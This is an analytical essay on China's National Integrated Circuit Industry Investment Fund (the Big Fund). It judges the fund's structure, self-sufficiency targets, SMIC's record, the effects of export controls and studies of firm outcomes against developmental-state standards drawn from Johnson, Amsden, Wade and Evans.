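# China's Semiconductor Policy and the Big Fund, Judged by Developmental-State Standards

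## The Big Fund and the developmental-state criteria

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, is the Chinese central government's main vehicle for investing in domestic chipmakers. Two ministries set it up in September 2014. It has raised about 687 billion yuan (close to US$100 billion) over three rounds and has bought shares in many of the country's leading semiconductor companies.

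Scholars often compare such programmes with the industrial policies of postwar Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They define a developmental state as one that steers industrial catch-up through a capable bureaucracy and selective support for firms. They repeatedly attribute the success of this approach to two conditions, that officials pursued policy goals rather than private gain and that firms had to deliver results in return for state money. China's spending and the number of factories it has built do not alone show whether its chip policy meets those conditions.

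### Why China set up the fund

A chip goes through three stages: design, manufacturing, and then assembly, testing and packaging. Intel and Samsung do all three, while many other companies specialise. A foundry manufactures chips designed by other companies. TSMC in Taiwan is the best known, and SMIC is the largest in mainland China. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as 28 nm or 7 nm, and a smaller number means a more advanced one. *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (VerWey, 2019) defined the "leading edge" at the time as 14 nm or below and reported that TSMC expected its newest factory to cost $16 billion.

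China needs far more chips than its own companies make. According to VerWey's figures, it had consumed more chips than the rest of the world every year since 2012, largely because factories in China assemble about 90 percent of the world's smartphones and 65 percent of the world's personal computers. Foreign companies supplied roughly 90 percent of the chips China consumed.

The state had tried to change this before. By 1985 its factories had spent 1.3 billion yuan on 24 second-hand production lines, and only one factory met its production targets. In the 1990s the government concentrated its money on single firms. Project 908 gave Huajing 2 billion yuan and a joint venture with America's Lucent. The project took eight years to get from idea to production, and by then its chips lagged behind those of the industry's leaders. Project 909 went better at first, and Huahong started making memory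 chips with Japan's NEC on schedule. But NEC copied the layout of an existing plant and staffed the new one mainly with Japanese engineers, so the Chinese side learned little. When the memory market turned down, Huahong lost 700 million yuan in one year.

Too little scale was part of the trouble. Huajing's 2 billion yuan came to about $377 million, a small sum in an industry where one factory can cost billions. Naughton (2021), in *The Rise of China's Industrial Policy, 1978-2020*, cites a Chinese brokerage's view from 2014 that a big investment in chip factories can make a lot of money, a medium one cannot make a profit and a small one loses money. In June 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines that called for a national fund, whose core purpose was to help existing companies reach the scale they needed.

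### How the fund invests

The Big Fund is a guidance fund, a state-sponsored fund that buys stakes in firms in sectors the government has chosen. Its sponsors were the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Finance. For the first round, the Ministry of Finance put in 36 billion yuan, the investment arm of China Development Bank (a state policy bank) 22 billion, and the state tobacco monopoly 11 billion. An investment company owned by the city of Beijing added 10 billion. Similar companies from Shanghai and Wuhan added 5 billion each, as did China Mobile, the state telephone company. The tobacco monopoly seems to have joined because it had cash. In Naughton's reading, the cities expected the fund to invest locally, and Wuhan did receive a great deal of investment. An issue of preferred shares in early 2015 raised another 40 billion and brought the total to 138.72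 billion.

Officials have described the fund as a way to draw in outside money and credit it with mobilising 514.5 billion yuan of "social capital". Naughton calls that claim "rather nonsensical", because the fund's own capital all came from state entities and it often bought shares in companies that already had other investors.

The fund's board sets strategy and approves major projects. A separate company, Sino IC Capital, makes the investments and manages the money day to day. China Development Bank set up this company in August 2014 and holds 45 percent of it. The rules for guidance funds bar the government bodies that set up a fund from interfering in its daily operations. Sino IC Capital's first head came from banking rather than electronics, which people in the industry took as a sign that the fund was serious about earning a return.

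The fund buys minority stakes, in Phase I mostly in companies that already had products and needed capital to grow. It has bought newly issued shares, which give the company cash to build with. It has also bought existing shares on the market, in which case the cash goes to the previous owner and the company gains only a firmer share price and a visible state backer. Within about twelve months, the fund had invested in the largest Chinese company in each of design, manufacturing, packaging and equipment. By September 2017 it had promised 100.3 billion yuan to 55 projects, according to I-Connect007's *Chinese Government Continues 'Big Fund' to Support Key Semiconductor Sectors in China*. Between late 2017 and mid-2018, it spent almost 25 billion yuan on 15 purchases of existing shares. Naughton could not tell whether the aim was to strengthen those firms, prop up a weak stock market or just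 use up the remaining money.

The Big Fund can also exchange one stake for another without receiving cash. *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (Cao, 2026) reports that SMIC took full ownership of a Beijing subsidiary in June 2026 by buying the 49 percent held by five outside shareholders, including the Big Fund. SMIC paid them with 547 million new shares, worth 40.6 billion yuan, and the fund became SMIC's third-largest shareholder.

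Share ownership differs from a grant, which leaves the state with no claim on the firm, and from a cheap loan, which has a repayment date. A shareholder shares in profits and losses, has a vote, and can refuse to invest more or sell its stake. On paper, this gives the state better tools for disciplining a firm than a subsidy does. It also makes it easier to put off dealing with failure, because a loan in default forces somebody to act, while a poor shareholding can stay on the books for years.

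The fund's terms allow it to be patient. Its original target was a return of 5 percent a year, already low for a risky industry. According to Naughton's industry sources, the fund had to admit that it could not reach even that on all its investments, and it split off a "strategic" sub-fund with a target of zero. The Ministry of Finance could set money aside to cover the fixed return on the preferred shares if profits fell short. The managers reportedly keep a generous part of any return above target and probably suffer no penalty for missing it. The planning ministry's model rules for guidance funds say managers should be rewarded for, in this order, the value of assets under management, past returns, and consistency with industrial policy. Such terms give a manager much more reason to invest heavily in approved sectors than to cut off a weak firm.

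### Three rounds of capital

Phase I raised its 138.7 billion yuan in 2014 and early 2015. The plan was to put about half into new chip factories, 20 to 30 percent into mergers and acquisitions, and 10 percent into chip design. Manufacturing ended up with 60 to 70 percent, according to the market-research firm TrendForce (2025), while equipment and materials got only about 1 percent each. The resulting gap in equipment and materials hurt China later, when the United States and its allies imposed export controls restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to the country.

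Phase II followed in 2019 with about 204 billion yuan. I-Connect007 had reported that design would get a larger share this time, but the brokerage CSC Financial estimated that three-quarters of the money went into chip factories again.

Phase III, set up in May 2024, is larger than the first two phases combined, with 344 billion yuan from 19 state-owned investors led by the Ministry of Finance, according to Caixin's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into 'Big Fund III' to Boost Chip Development* (2024). Six big state banks hold about a third of it. Its fifteen-year term, to 2039, gives slow technical projects time to mature but also postpones the point at which their returns must be calculated.

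The Big Fund's priorities have moved away from factories in Phase III. TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (August 2026), drawing on the Chinese trade outlet ijiwei, lists them as advanced packaging (joining several chips in one unit), equipment and materials, and computing chips of the kind that run AI systems. The known investments fit that list. TrendForce reports that Phase III has invested in AKM Meadville, which makes the boards on which packaged chips sit, and, through a separate National AI Industry Investment Fund, in a developer of high-performance computing chips. Phase III has also backed Piotech Jianke, which makes equipment for stacking and bonding chips. In the first half of 2025, Piotech Jianke had revenue of 1.1 million yuan and lost 37 million yuan. Phase I bought into firms with a sales record, but a company at this stage has almost none, so any standard for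 judging it would have to be technical.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data, is also a state priority, though the evidence comes from the ministries, not the fund. DIGITIMES's *China elevates HBM and HBF in five-year plan* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the industry and planning ministries named HBM a priority for memory research, the first time it had been named one in a plan for electronics manufacturing.

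### What the East Asian cases required of the state

The criteria come from four books, each based on close study of particular countries. Chalmers Johnson's *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982) examines Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry. Its model has four elements: a small, elite bureaucracy; politicians who leave it room to act; methods of intervention that keep firms competing; and a pilot agency, which designs industrial policy and coordinates the rest of the government. The pilot agency matters because trade protection, credit and technology licences do little if separate offices grant them for separate reasons.

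Alice Amsden's *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), on South Korea, supplies the condition most relevant to an investment fund, which is that the state must demand results in return for its support. Yang (2018), in *China's Image from the Perspective of the Developmental State*, sums up Amsden's explanation as government subsidies that distorted prices, which omits this condition. Plenty of poor countries subsidised industry and distorted prices, and many of them got sheltered, inefficient firms. In Amsden's account, South Korea differed because business groups that received cheap credit had to meet measurable performance standards, such as export volumes. Groups that met them got more support and entry into new industries, and the state let badly run ones fail or passed their businesses to better managers.

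In *Governing the Market* (1990), which deals mainly with Taiwan, Robert Wade asked whether the state changed what firms did. He distinguished cases where officials led the market into investments that firms would not have made alone from cases where officials followed it by funding plans that firms already had. Naughton observes that Chinese policy-makers are happy to pick winners after the event, and the Big Fund's early Phase I purchases, one leading company per link in the chain, look much like that. By Wade's test, these purchases count as leadership only if the companies then built something they would otherwise have delayed or never attempted.

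Peter Evans's *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), which compares the computer industries of Brazil, India and South Korea, adds that officials need close ties to firms to know what is feasible. They also need a professional career structure of their own, or those ties will turn into favours. A fund that owns shares in the firms it supports already has close ties to them, but its autonomy is doubtful. Together, the four books yield two tests. The first is bureaucratic discipline, meaning that officials follow policy goals, resist capture and private gain, and withdraw support from firms that fail. The second is whether support depends on performance.

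### Why exports made a good test

Every subsidy programme has an information problem, because the firm knows more about its technology than the ministry does and has an incentive to exaggerate. South Korea addressed this by watching exports. A buyer in Chicago had no obligation to the government in Seoul and could choose a Japanese supplier instead, so an order from that buyer was independent evidence of quality and price. Customs officers could count such orders, and much of the state's cheap export credit went to firms that could show a confirmed foreign order.

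Exports were an imperfect test, because a firm with a protected home market could charge high prices there and sell abroad at a loss. Its exports then showed only that foreigners would buy the product at some price. Even so, foreign customers would not keep buying goods that did not work.

Replacing imports gives no such check. If tariffs, purchasing rules or official pressure steer buyers towards domestic chips, sales rise whether or not the chips improve. A domestic sale is informative when the buyer is free to import and still chooses the local product, but policies to raise the self-sufficiency rate (the share of China's chip demand met by production in China) tend to narrow that choice, and foreign export controls have narrowed it further. Industry sources told Naughton that the Big Fund's managers understand their main objectives to be import substitution, acquiring intellectual property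 and building a domestic industry, a list that does not include exports. VerWey also raised the possibility that Chinese firms would develop products only for the Chinese market and fail to compete abroad.

Raw trade figures are a poor measure of how Chinese-owned chipmakers do on the export test, because in 2017 nearly 60 percent of American semiconductor imports from China came from subsidiaries of American companies. The test may also be harder for China to pass than it was for its neighbours. Yang points out that Japan and South Korea sold into Western markets during the Cold War while the United States tolerated their closed markets at home. Chinese chipmakers get no such tolerance, and weak foreign sales may partly reflect politics.

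### Whether the model fits China at all

Naughton rejects the comparison with Japan and South Korea. Those countries added industrial policy to economies based on markets and small firms, whereas China began with total state control and spent thirty years dismantling it. Since about 2010, China has also put far more into its chosen sectors than either country did, in absolute terms and as a share of the economy. The Chinese state invests directly, while Japan and South Korea mostly offered preferential policies and left the investing to large corporations. Japan and South Korea were trying to catch up with known leaders in established industries, but Naughton argues that China has mainly tried to leap ahead in new fields where no one is entrenched yet.

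The last of these points doesn't fit chips well. Few industries have leaders as entrenched as TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and VerWey describes the Chinese plans as a "fast-follower" strategy, which is the older kind of catch-up. Naughton's history is also too sweeping for this sector. The claim that China had no industrial policy before 2006 depends on defining such policy as selective intervention backed by real money, and Projects 908 and 909 appear to meet that definition. The argument about scale and direct investment is much stronger, and the Big Fund is a good example of both.

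Chen and Tang (2025), in *When China's Industrial Policy Works*, take the opposite view and call China a typical East Asian developmental state with a long socialist legacy. They list five features of the type:

- a leadership committed to development or catch-up, as a form of economic nationalism;
- a fairly capable state with a cohesive, meritocratic bureaucracy;
- officials who are mostly insulated from business yet work closely with it (Evans's embedded autonomy);
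- coordinated industrial policies aimed at particular strategic industries;
- a pilot organisation in charge of designing and coordinating those policies.

They name the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, as China's pilot agency. They concede that the dominance of state-owned enterprises sets China apart from Japan and South Korea, but find a close parallel in Taiwan from the 1960s to the 1990s, where state firms held the strategic sectors and dominated the banks.

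Chen and Tang weaken their position by also saying that China's institutions can coordinate policy, "though not always", and that individual industries succeed or fail depending on whether coordination happened. If so, we can infer little about the chip industry from how the country as a whole is classified. The planning ministry was not one of the Big Fund's two sponsors, so whether the sector has a pilot agency has to be shown separately. Chen and Tang do keep the export test, measuring an industry's catch-up in the market by its exports of high-end products.

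Yang's survey shows how much of this disagreement depends on definitions. The economist John Knight counts a state as developmental if it puts economic growth first and arranges its institutions and incentives to achieve it, whether or not growth follows. China easily meets this definition, but so would a government that pursued growth this way and wasted everything it spent. Amsden's condition is stricter, and it applies whether or not China is called developmental. If money without conditions makes firms dependent, it should do so in a one-party state with a command-economy past as well, and Naughton's point about scale means that a mistake would do more damage.

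Judging the Big Fund by these criteria raises four factual questions. Did the government set measurable standards? Did it tie them to the money that particular firms received, and not just to the industry as a whole? When a firm fell short, did the state refuse the next investment, sell its stake in the firm or let the firm fail? And were the officials and fund managers who chose the firms accountable for their choices before things went wrong, as well as after?

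## Official targets compared with results

Since 2014 the Chinese government has published numerical goals for the chip industry, but it is less clear which were official, what exactly they measured, and whether any company had to meet them.

### Where the targets came from

In the June 2014 guideline that led to the Big Fund, the State Council set goals for 2015, 2020 and 2030. The Wire China's *Big Fund — Projected Timeline* (2025) gives them in English. Industry sales were to pass 350 billion yuan in 2015 and then grow by more than 20 percent a year until 2020. By 2020, factories were to be mass-producing chips at 16/14 nm, packaging and important areas of design were to be at the world's leading level, and foreign chipmakers were to be buying Chinese equipment and materials.

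In the Chinese text, which the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department has online, the goal for 2030 is for the main parts of the industry to be "advanced" and for several companies to be in the world's first rank. The text uses the stronger word "leading" for design and packaging in 2020. China Daily (2014) reported the 2030 goal as reaching the "leading international level", and people often describe it as world leadership, but both descriptions are stronger than the Chinese wording.

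The best-known figures are 40 percent self-sufficiency in chips by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. Chai, in *China IC self-sufficiency rate to reach 40% by 2020*, and Tiffert, in *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism*, attribute them to Made in China 2025, the State Council's manufacturing plan of May 2015. But according to *State Council Releases 'China Manufacturing 2025' Plan*, a summary by the American technology trade group USITO, the plan's 40 and 70 percent goals apply more broadly to critical basic components, such as those in aerospace, railways and domestic appliances.

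That autumn, an advisory committee under a vice premier issued a roadmap with separate figures for chips. The committee expected output in China to meet 49 percent of domestic demand by 2020 and 75 percent by 2030 (*Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025*, translated by CSET, 2020). A 2017 revision raised these figures to 58 and 80 percent. Kim and VerWey (2019), in *The Potential Impacts of the Made in China 2025 Roadmap*, call the roadmap's goals non-binding.

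In September 2026, the industry and planning ministries issued the newest plan, which covers all electronics manufacturing. They expect the sector's larger companies to have revenue above 30 trillion yuan (US$4.5 trillion) by 2030 and to spend 3.5 percent of revenue on research and development. Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026) reports that chips come first among the tasks for strengthening the industry's foundations, but the revenue and research figures also cover products such as phones, computers and batteries. Thirteen industry executives separately proposed a target of 80 percent self-sufficiency in chips by 2030, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026).

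### How to calculate self-sufficiency

The rate is a simple fraction:

*self-sufficiency rate = value of chips produced in China ÷ value of chips bought in China × 100*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese demand for chips is 100, factories in China produce 24, and Chinese-owned companies make 12 of those 24. The self-sufficiency rate is 24 percent if it counts all production in China and 12 percent if it counts only production by Chinese-owned companies. A Samsung factory in Xi'an raises only the first figure.

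Estimates of the share of China's chip demand met by production in China vary widely. The 2017 roadmap put it at 33 percent in 2016. The market-research firm IC Insights, which Kim and VerWey cite, put it at 15.3 percent in 2018 ($23.8 billion of production in a $155 billion market). Kim and VerWey point out that the roadmap counted foreign-owned factories and assumed that every chip made in China was used there. Demand is just as hard to measure, because it normally includes chips that go into phones and computers for export. Without those, they estimate, China would account for about 20 percent of world chip consumption, while the roadmap had it at more than half.

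Tiffert reports IC Insights estimates for 2020 of 15.9 percent by location and 5.9 percent by ownership, both far below the 40 percent target and the roadmap's 49 percent. In early 2021, IC Insights forecast that the rates would reach only 19.4 and 7.5 percent in 2025.

More recent estimates are much higher. TrendForce, citing the newspaper Nikkei, reports that Chinese companies accounted for 33 percent of domestic supply in 2024. The Economics Observatory cites a forecast of 50 percent for 2025 but does not define the measure. Tom's Hardware's *Goals of 'Made in China 2025' Are Unachievable* quotes Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua University professor and industry-association official, as saying that the share rose from 13 percent in 2013 to 41.4 percent in 2022 but that 70 percent was still nearly unattainable.

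Four years of growth can't plausibly explain a rise from 5.9 to 33 percent. The higher estimates probably count all sales by Chinese design companies, including chips that foreign foundries make for them, while IC Insights counted what factories produced. Treating the difference between the two series as progress would therefore be a mistake. But none of these estimates reaches the 70 percent target.

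Even an accurate self-sufficiency rate is a poor measure of supply security. Evertiq's *Without technology, China's 'MIC 2025' to fall short of its goals* reports that IC Insights called it naive to regard any figure below 100 percent as self-sufficiency, because the lack of one cheap chip can hold up a manufacturer.

### Mature chips, memory, advanced logic and equipment

China's best results are in mature chips, broadly those at 28 nm and above, which go into cars, appliances and industrial machines. The industry body SEMI projects that China's share of world capacity for these chips will rise from 25 percent in 2024 to 42 percent in 2028, according to TrendForce. In *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, Hsiao (2026) found that Chinese foundries ran at full capacity, raised prices and made money at mature nodes in the first half of 2026. Their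 customers were largely Chinese, so this is weaker evidence than foreign orders would be.

Global Times reports that China exported a record $201.9 billion of chips in 2025, up 26.8 percent, but the total doesn't separate Chinese from foreign companies. Kim and VerWey note that foreign producers such as SK Hynix and Samsung accounted for most chip production in China in 2018, and that almost none of that year's $43 billion of memory exports came from Chinese-owned factories.

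Chinese memory companies have since improved. Yangtze Memory (YMTC) raised its share of world production of NAND flash, the memory that stores data in phones, from 1 percent in 2020 to about 5 percent in 2021. According to Tiffert, YMTC reportedly had $24 billion in subsidies, and in 2022 it released the first NAND chips with more than 200 layers. ChangXin (CXMT), which makes DRAM, a computer's working memory, had only 1.4 percent of the DRAM market in 2021.

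China remains weaker in advanced logic chips, the processors in phones and AI systems. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* concluded in 2025 that Chinese firms still lagged significantly in advanced semiconductors. Li (2026), in *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand*, reports a forecast of 66 percent self-sufficiency at advanced nodes, but only by 2035. Change is faster in AI chips. DIGITIMES's *中國AI晶片加速自主化 2026年本土方案比重望突破50%* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that domestic products could exceed half of AI chip shipments in China in 2026. These products come from suppliers such as Huawei and Alibaba, and chips designed in China may be made elsewhere.

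China's progress in chipmaking equipment varies by type of machine. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, reports that Chinese suppliers made about 35 percent of the tools in China's chip factories in 2025, up from 25 percent a year earlier. The Economics Observatory finds that China is highly self-sufficient in cleaning, etching and polishing tools but still depends on foreign suppliers for lithography (printing the circuit pattern), measurement and ion implantation. A production line needs all of these, so China couldn't necessarily equip 35 percent of its lines with Chinese tools alone. Tiffert judged in 2023 that a complete set of Chinese tools would work only down to 90 nm.

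### Which targets China met

China roughly met its sales target. A digest of a 2020 industry conference, *第23届中国集成电路制造年会简报*, reports sales of 759 billion yuan in 2019. Sales grew by an average of about 21 percent a year from the guideline's 350 billion in 2015, though growth in 2019 was 16.2 percent. The total combines the sales of designers, factories and packaging companies, so it can count the same chip more than once.

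Production at 14 nm also began on time. EIS's *China chips lag government targets* (2020), summarising DIGITIMES's research arm, reported that volume production had begun by August 2020 but that Chinese manufacturing was still three generations behind its foreign competitors.

| Goal | Standing | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales growth above 20% a year to 2020 | State Council guideline | About 21% a year to 2019, and slowing | Roughly met |
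| 16/14 nm mass production by 2020 | State Council guideline | In production by 2020, in small volumes | Met, narrowly |
| World-leading design in key areas by 2020 | State Council guideline | No measure specified | Unmeasurable |
| 49% (later 58%) of demand by 2020 | Advisory roadmap | 15.9% by location, 5.9% by ownership | Missed |
| 40% by 2020, 70% by 2025 | Common reading of Made in China 2025 | 2020: as above; 2024–25: 33% to 50% | Missed |
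| Half of process equipment Chinese-made | Advisory roadmap, by process node | About 35% of all installed tools in 2025 | Below half; unmeasurable by node |
| "Advanced" level across the industry by 2030 | State Council guideline | No measure specified | Unmeasurable |
| 30 trillion yuan revenue and 3.5% R&D by 2030 | Ministry plan for all electronics | 9.41 trillion yuan revenue in the first half of 2026 | Not yet due |

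The guideline's 2020 goals were vague, which made it easy to declare them met. *2019年中国集成电路产业政策分析* (2019), a report by the consultancy 头豹研究院, found that China had largely reached them a year early, but that policy had achieved little in chip design, where the guideline's goal was world-leading technology.

### SMIC's record

SMIC is the best single case for judging the policy, because it is China's most advanced foundry and 头豹研究院 names it as a main recipient of Phase I money. The OECD, whose figures Tiffert cites, calculated that state subsidies equalled 40 percent of SMIC's revenue between 2014 and 2018, compared with about 3 percent for TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

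SMIC reached 14 nm around the turn of 2020. A July 2020 brokerage note, *中芯国际系列一：中国“芯”，制造崛起*, describes the process as in mass production and forecasts that it will bring in 10 percent of revenue at some point in 2021. Tiffert dates mass production to 2022. The dates may differ because the two sources use different wafer volumes to define mass production.

The next step was harder because SMIC could not buy extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Older machines use deep-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm, too long to print the finest lines of a 7 nm chip in one exposure. A factory can instead split one layer of the pattern over several exposures. Each extra exposure takes machine time and must line up almost perfectly with the last, so costs rise and more chips fail. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips this way too, but then moved to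 EUV, whose 13.5 nm light prints the same patterns in fewer exposures.

A simple 7 nm chip from SMIC appeared in 2022. In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 phone, whose main processor was far more complex. The Canadian firm TechInsights took the phone apart and found that SMIC had made the processor with a 7 nm process. Lim (2024), in *China is 'doubling down' on local chip development*, notes that the processor surprised the US government, which had expected its controls to prevent such a chip. In December 2025 TechInsights examined a newer Huawei phone processor and found a denser SMIC process that still fell well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

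A teardown can show that a factory made a chip, but not the factory's yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. SMIC doesn't publish its yield. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for 7 nm and 5 nm production, and that its yield was less than a third of TSMC's. A year later, the newspaper put the yield on Huawei's latest AI chips at close to 40 percent, about double the earlier level. These figures come from unnamed industry sources and are now old.

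SMIC's finances are much better documented. 凤凰网's *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026) reports revenue of $3.19 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 33.9 percent more than a year earlier. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 22.0 to 29.9 percent. SMIC used 97.3 percent of its capacity, which had grown from 450,000 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month at the end of 2019 to 1.12 million. *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (文, 2026) reports that SMIC ranked second in the world by 2025 sales among companies that do only foundry work.

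Most of this growth probably comes from mature chips. 凤凰网 calculates average revenue of about $1,008 per 8-inch-equivalent wafer, or roughly $2,270 per 12-inch wafer, and 7 nm wafers normally sell for several times that. Expansion is also expensive. SMIC's second-quarter capital spending was $1.84 billion, according to 财联社's *中芯国际、华虹宏力，最新业绩公布* (2026), or about 61 percent of that quarter's revenue. In the third quarter, its operating cash flow halved and its net debt rose.

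A share swap in June 2026 made the Big Fund SMIC's third-largest shareholder. According to Cao, it was the largest merger or acquisition ever on Shanghai's STAR Market. SMIC issued new shares at about 74 yuan each in exchange for a stake in a subsidiary, founded in 2013, that runs 12-inch wafer production. The price of the stake implies that the whole subsidiary was worth about 83 billion yuan. SMIC's shares closed at 111.72 yuan on 12 November, giving the sellers a paper gain of about 50%.

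The swap also gave the fund an asset that is easier to sell than a minority stake in an unlisted factory, so its threat to leave is now more realistic. But a higher share price is an odd test of the policy, because it reflects the AI boom and investors' expectations of further state support as well as anything SMIC's engineers have done.

### Export controls

The United States had already restricted sales to the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei before it turned to SMIC. The main steps since then are:

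- **December 2020:** Washington put SMIC on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before selling it American technology.
- **October 2022:** The United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of tools for making advanced logic and memory. It added YMTC to the Entity List in December.
- **2023:** Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on chipmaking equipment, and Washington tightened its rules on AI chips.
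- **December 2024:** Washington extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and added about 140 more entities, many of them Chinese toolmakers.
- **May 2026:** US guidance required a licence for advanced AI chips going to any company with a Chinese ultimate parent, wherever that company is located, according to Global Times.

The US government has changed which AI chips it will license for export to China several times, but its restrictions on chipmaking tools have remained. The tool restrictions make it hard to tell how much of China's record is due to the Big Fund, because they improve some results and worsen others.

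American export controls deny Chinese factories the best equipment. Lim describes YMTC as on track to challenge its foreign rivals until its addition to the US Entity List in 2022 derailed it. A missed target in advanced chips may therefore reflect American policy more than Chinese waste. Companies could soften the effect by buying equipment early. The Economics Observatory reports that China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose 93 percent in the third quarter of 2023 and that imports of lithography machines nearly quadrupled. Some of the later growth in capacity probably came from those machines.

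On the demand side, the controls protect Chinese suppliers better than a tariff could. Linghao Bao, an analyst at Trivium China, told Lim that they make Chinese companies more willing to look for domestic alternatives. Liu (2026), in *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms*, reports that officials are also directly pressing Chinese AI companies to use more local chips. SMIC's revenue in China rose 22 percent in the second quarter of 2026, which its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed to AI demand, returning overseas orders and faster localisation, according to Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026). That figure does not show how much the fund contributed.

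The 2020 targets fell due just as Washington listed SMIC, so the equipment rules of 2022 can't explain why self-sufficiency was so low in 2020. Tiffert reports that production in China rose only from 15.1 to 17 percent of consumption between 2014 and 2021, a period that covers all of Phase I. That is a poor result for the fund's early years, even allowing for the time it takes to build a factory. The gains since 2022 are larger but much harder to attribute to the fund.

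### Why these were not Amsden's standards

The Chinese targets are numerical, like the export standards Amsden described, but no company's support depended on meeting them. The State Council addressed Made in China 2025 to provincial governments and ministries, as CSET's *Notice of the State Council on the Publication of Made in China* shows. A self-sufficiency rate is measured for the whole country, so a single company cannot meet or miss it on its own.

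The planners also did not tie new money to past results. The 2015 roadmap recommended enlarging the national fund, or adding second and third phases, "according to the needs of industrial development". Under that criterion, a shortfall is a reason to spend more. Phases II and III followed while the self-sufficiency goals were still unmet.

The 14 nm goal was set for the whole sector, but in practice it was a target for SMIC, the only Chinese foundry close to reaching it, and SMIC met it. South Korea could move its support from one business group to another, but Beijing had no second foundry at SMIC's level, so a threat to cut SMIC off for missing the goal would have been hard to believe.

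The State Council came closer to a real standard in 2020, when it offered tax breaks to chip manufacturers on condition that they worked at advanced nodes. Officials can check that condition for each company. Relief from profit tax also has the advantage of benefiting only companies that eventually make a profit. Still, a manufacturer can qualify with an advanced line that has poor yields and high prices, as long as profits elsewhere in the business cover the cost.

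## Studies of firms and institutions

State money can go to capable chipmakers and improve them even if officials set them no targets. Economists have looked for such effects in company accounts, while political scientists have compared China's chip industry with other industries and countries. There is fairly good evidence that the Big Fund invested in companies that were already doing well, but much weaker evidence that its money improved them.

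### Share prices after the fund invests

Luo, Song and Xie (2023), in *National Industrial Investment Fund and Enterprise Value*, studied whether chip companies became more valuable after the Big Fund bought shares in them. Their main measure was Tobin's Q, the market value of a company's assets divided by their replacement cost. They also used the price-to-book ratio, the share price divided by net assets per share.

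A company's value may rise after the fund invests simply because all chip companies are becoming more valuable. Luo and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences, a method that takes the change in companies with the investment and subtracts the change in companies without it. Their version is "staggered" because the fund bought into different companies in different years. These invented values of Tobin's Q show how it works:

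| Company | Fund invests in | 2015 | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2016 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| B | 2018 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| C | never | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Between 2015 and 2017, A gained 1.0 and C gained 0.5, so the estimated effect of the fund is 0.5. Between 2017 and 2019, B gained 0.7 and C gained 0.3, so the estimate is 0.4. The average effect is 0.45 if A and B would have gained only as much as C without the fund. In the staggered version, the usual regression also compares B with A, which can distort the estimate. A gained another 0.6 after its own investment, so that comparison puts the effect on B at only 0.1. Newer methods leave out such comparisons, but Luo and colleagues used the usual regression.

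The study covers 165 chip companies listed in mainland China from 2014 to 2021, with 1,014 annual observations. After adjusting for size, debt, profitability and other differences, it estimated that the fund's investment raised Tobin's Q by 0.72 and the price-to-book ratio by 1.22. The average Q without the fund's money was about 2.7, so the estimated effect on Q is large. That estimate fell to 0.44 when each funded company was matched with a similar one that had received no money from the fund. The study found no significant effect among chip designers.

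Luo and colleagues propose two reasons for the rise: the fund made it easier for companies to raise money, and it gave other investors confidence. Neither test of these reasons is very convincing. One of their two measures of financing difficulty depends only on a company's size and age, so new capital changes it whether or not banks have become more willing to lend. They measured confidence by share returns, which were about 17 percentage points a year higher after the fund invested. Since Tobin's Q already depends on the share price, this nearly repeats the main result.

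A bigger problem is that the fund may have chosen companies that were already improving. Luo and colleagues reject this because the chosen companies and the others had moved in parallel beforehand, but that seems inconsistent with their year-by-year estimates. Relative to other companies, the chosen companies' Q was 0.75 below its baseline four years before the fund invested and 0.13 below it one year before. That rise of about 0.6 is nearly as large as the effect they attribute to the fund. In the three years after the investment, no estimate is significantly above zero.

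The sample also leaves out the cases most likely to reflect badly on the fund. Luo and colleagues removed companies under "special treatment", the stock exchanges' label for those in financial trouble. They also had no data on unlisted companies, and only 23 of the 81 Phase I projects they count were direct investments in listed ones. A high share price does not necessarily reflect technical progress either, because investors may pay more for a company that they expect the state to rescue or send customers to.

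### Innovation and productivity

Other studies of the Big Fund look at outcomes closer to technical ability. Zhang and Zheng (2021), in *国家产业投资基金与企业创新*, used data on listed companies from 2009 to 2019 and found that the fund raised innovation spending and, to some extent, innovation output, mainly in large companies. *Can Industrial Investment Funds Incentivize Corporate Technological Innovation?* (2024), which covers 2010 to 2020, reports better-quality innovation, with clear gains among young and small companies. The two studies measure different outcomes, so both findings could be right, but together they give the fund's managers little guidance on which companies to back.

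*Research on the innovation incentive effect of the National Industrial Investment Fund* (2024) bears more directly on discipline. It covers listed chip companies from 2009 to 2021 and reports that the fund's investment led to more substantive innovation and less short-term and self-interested behaviour by managers. If that is right, the fund monitors managers somewhat as a watchful shareholder would, but this is a different kind of discipline from withholding money from a company whose technology falls behind.

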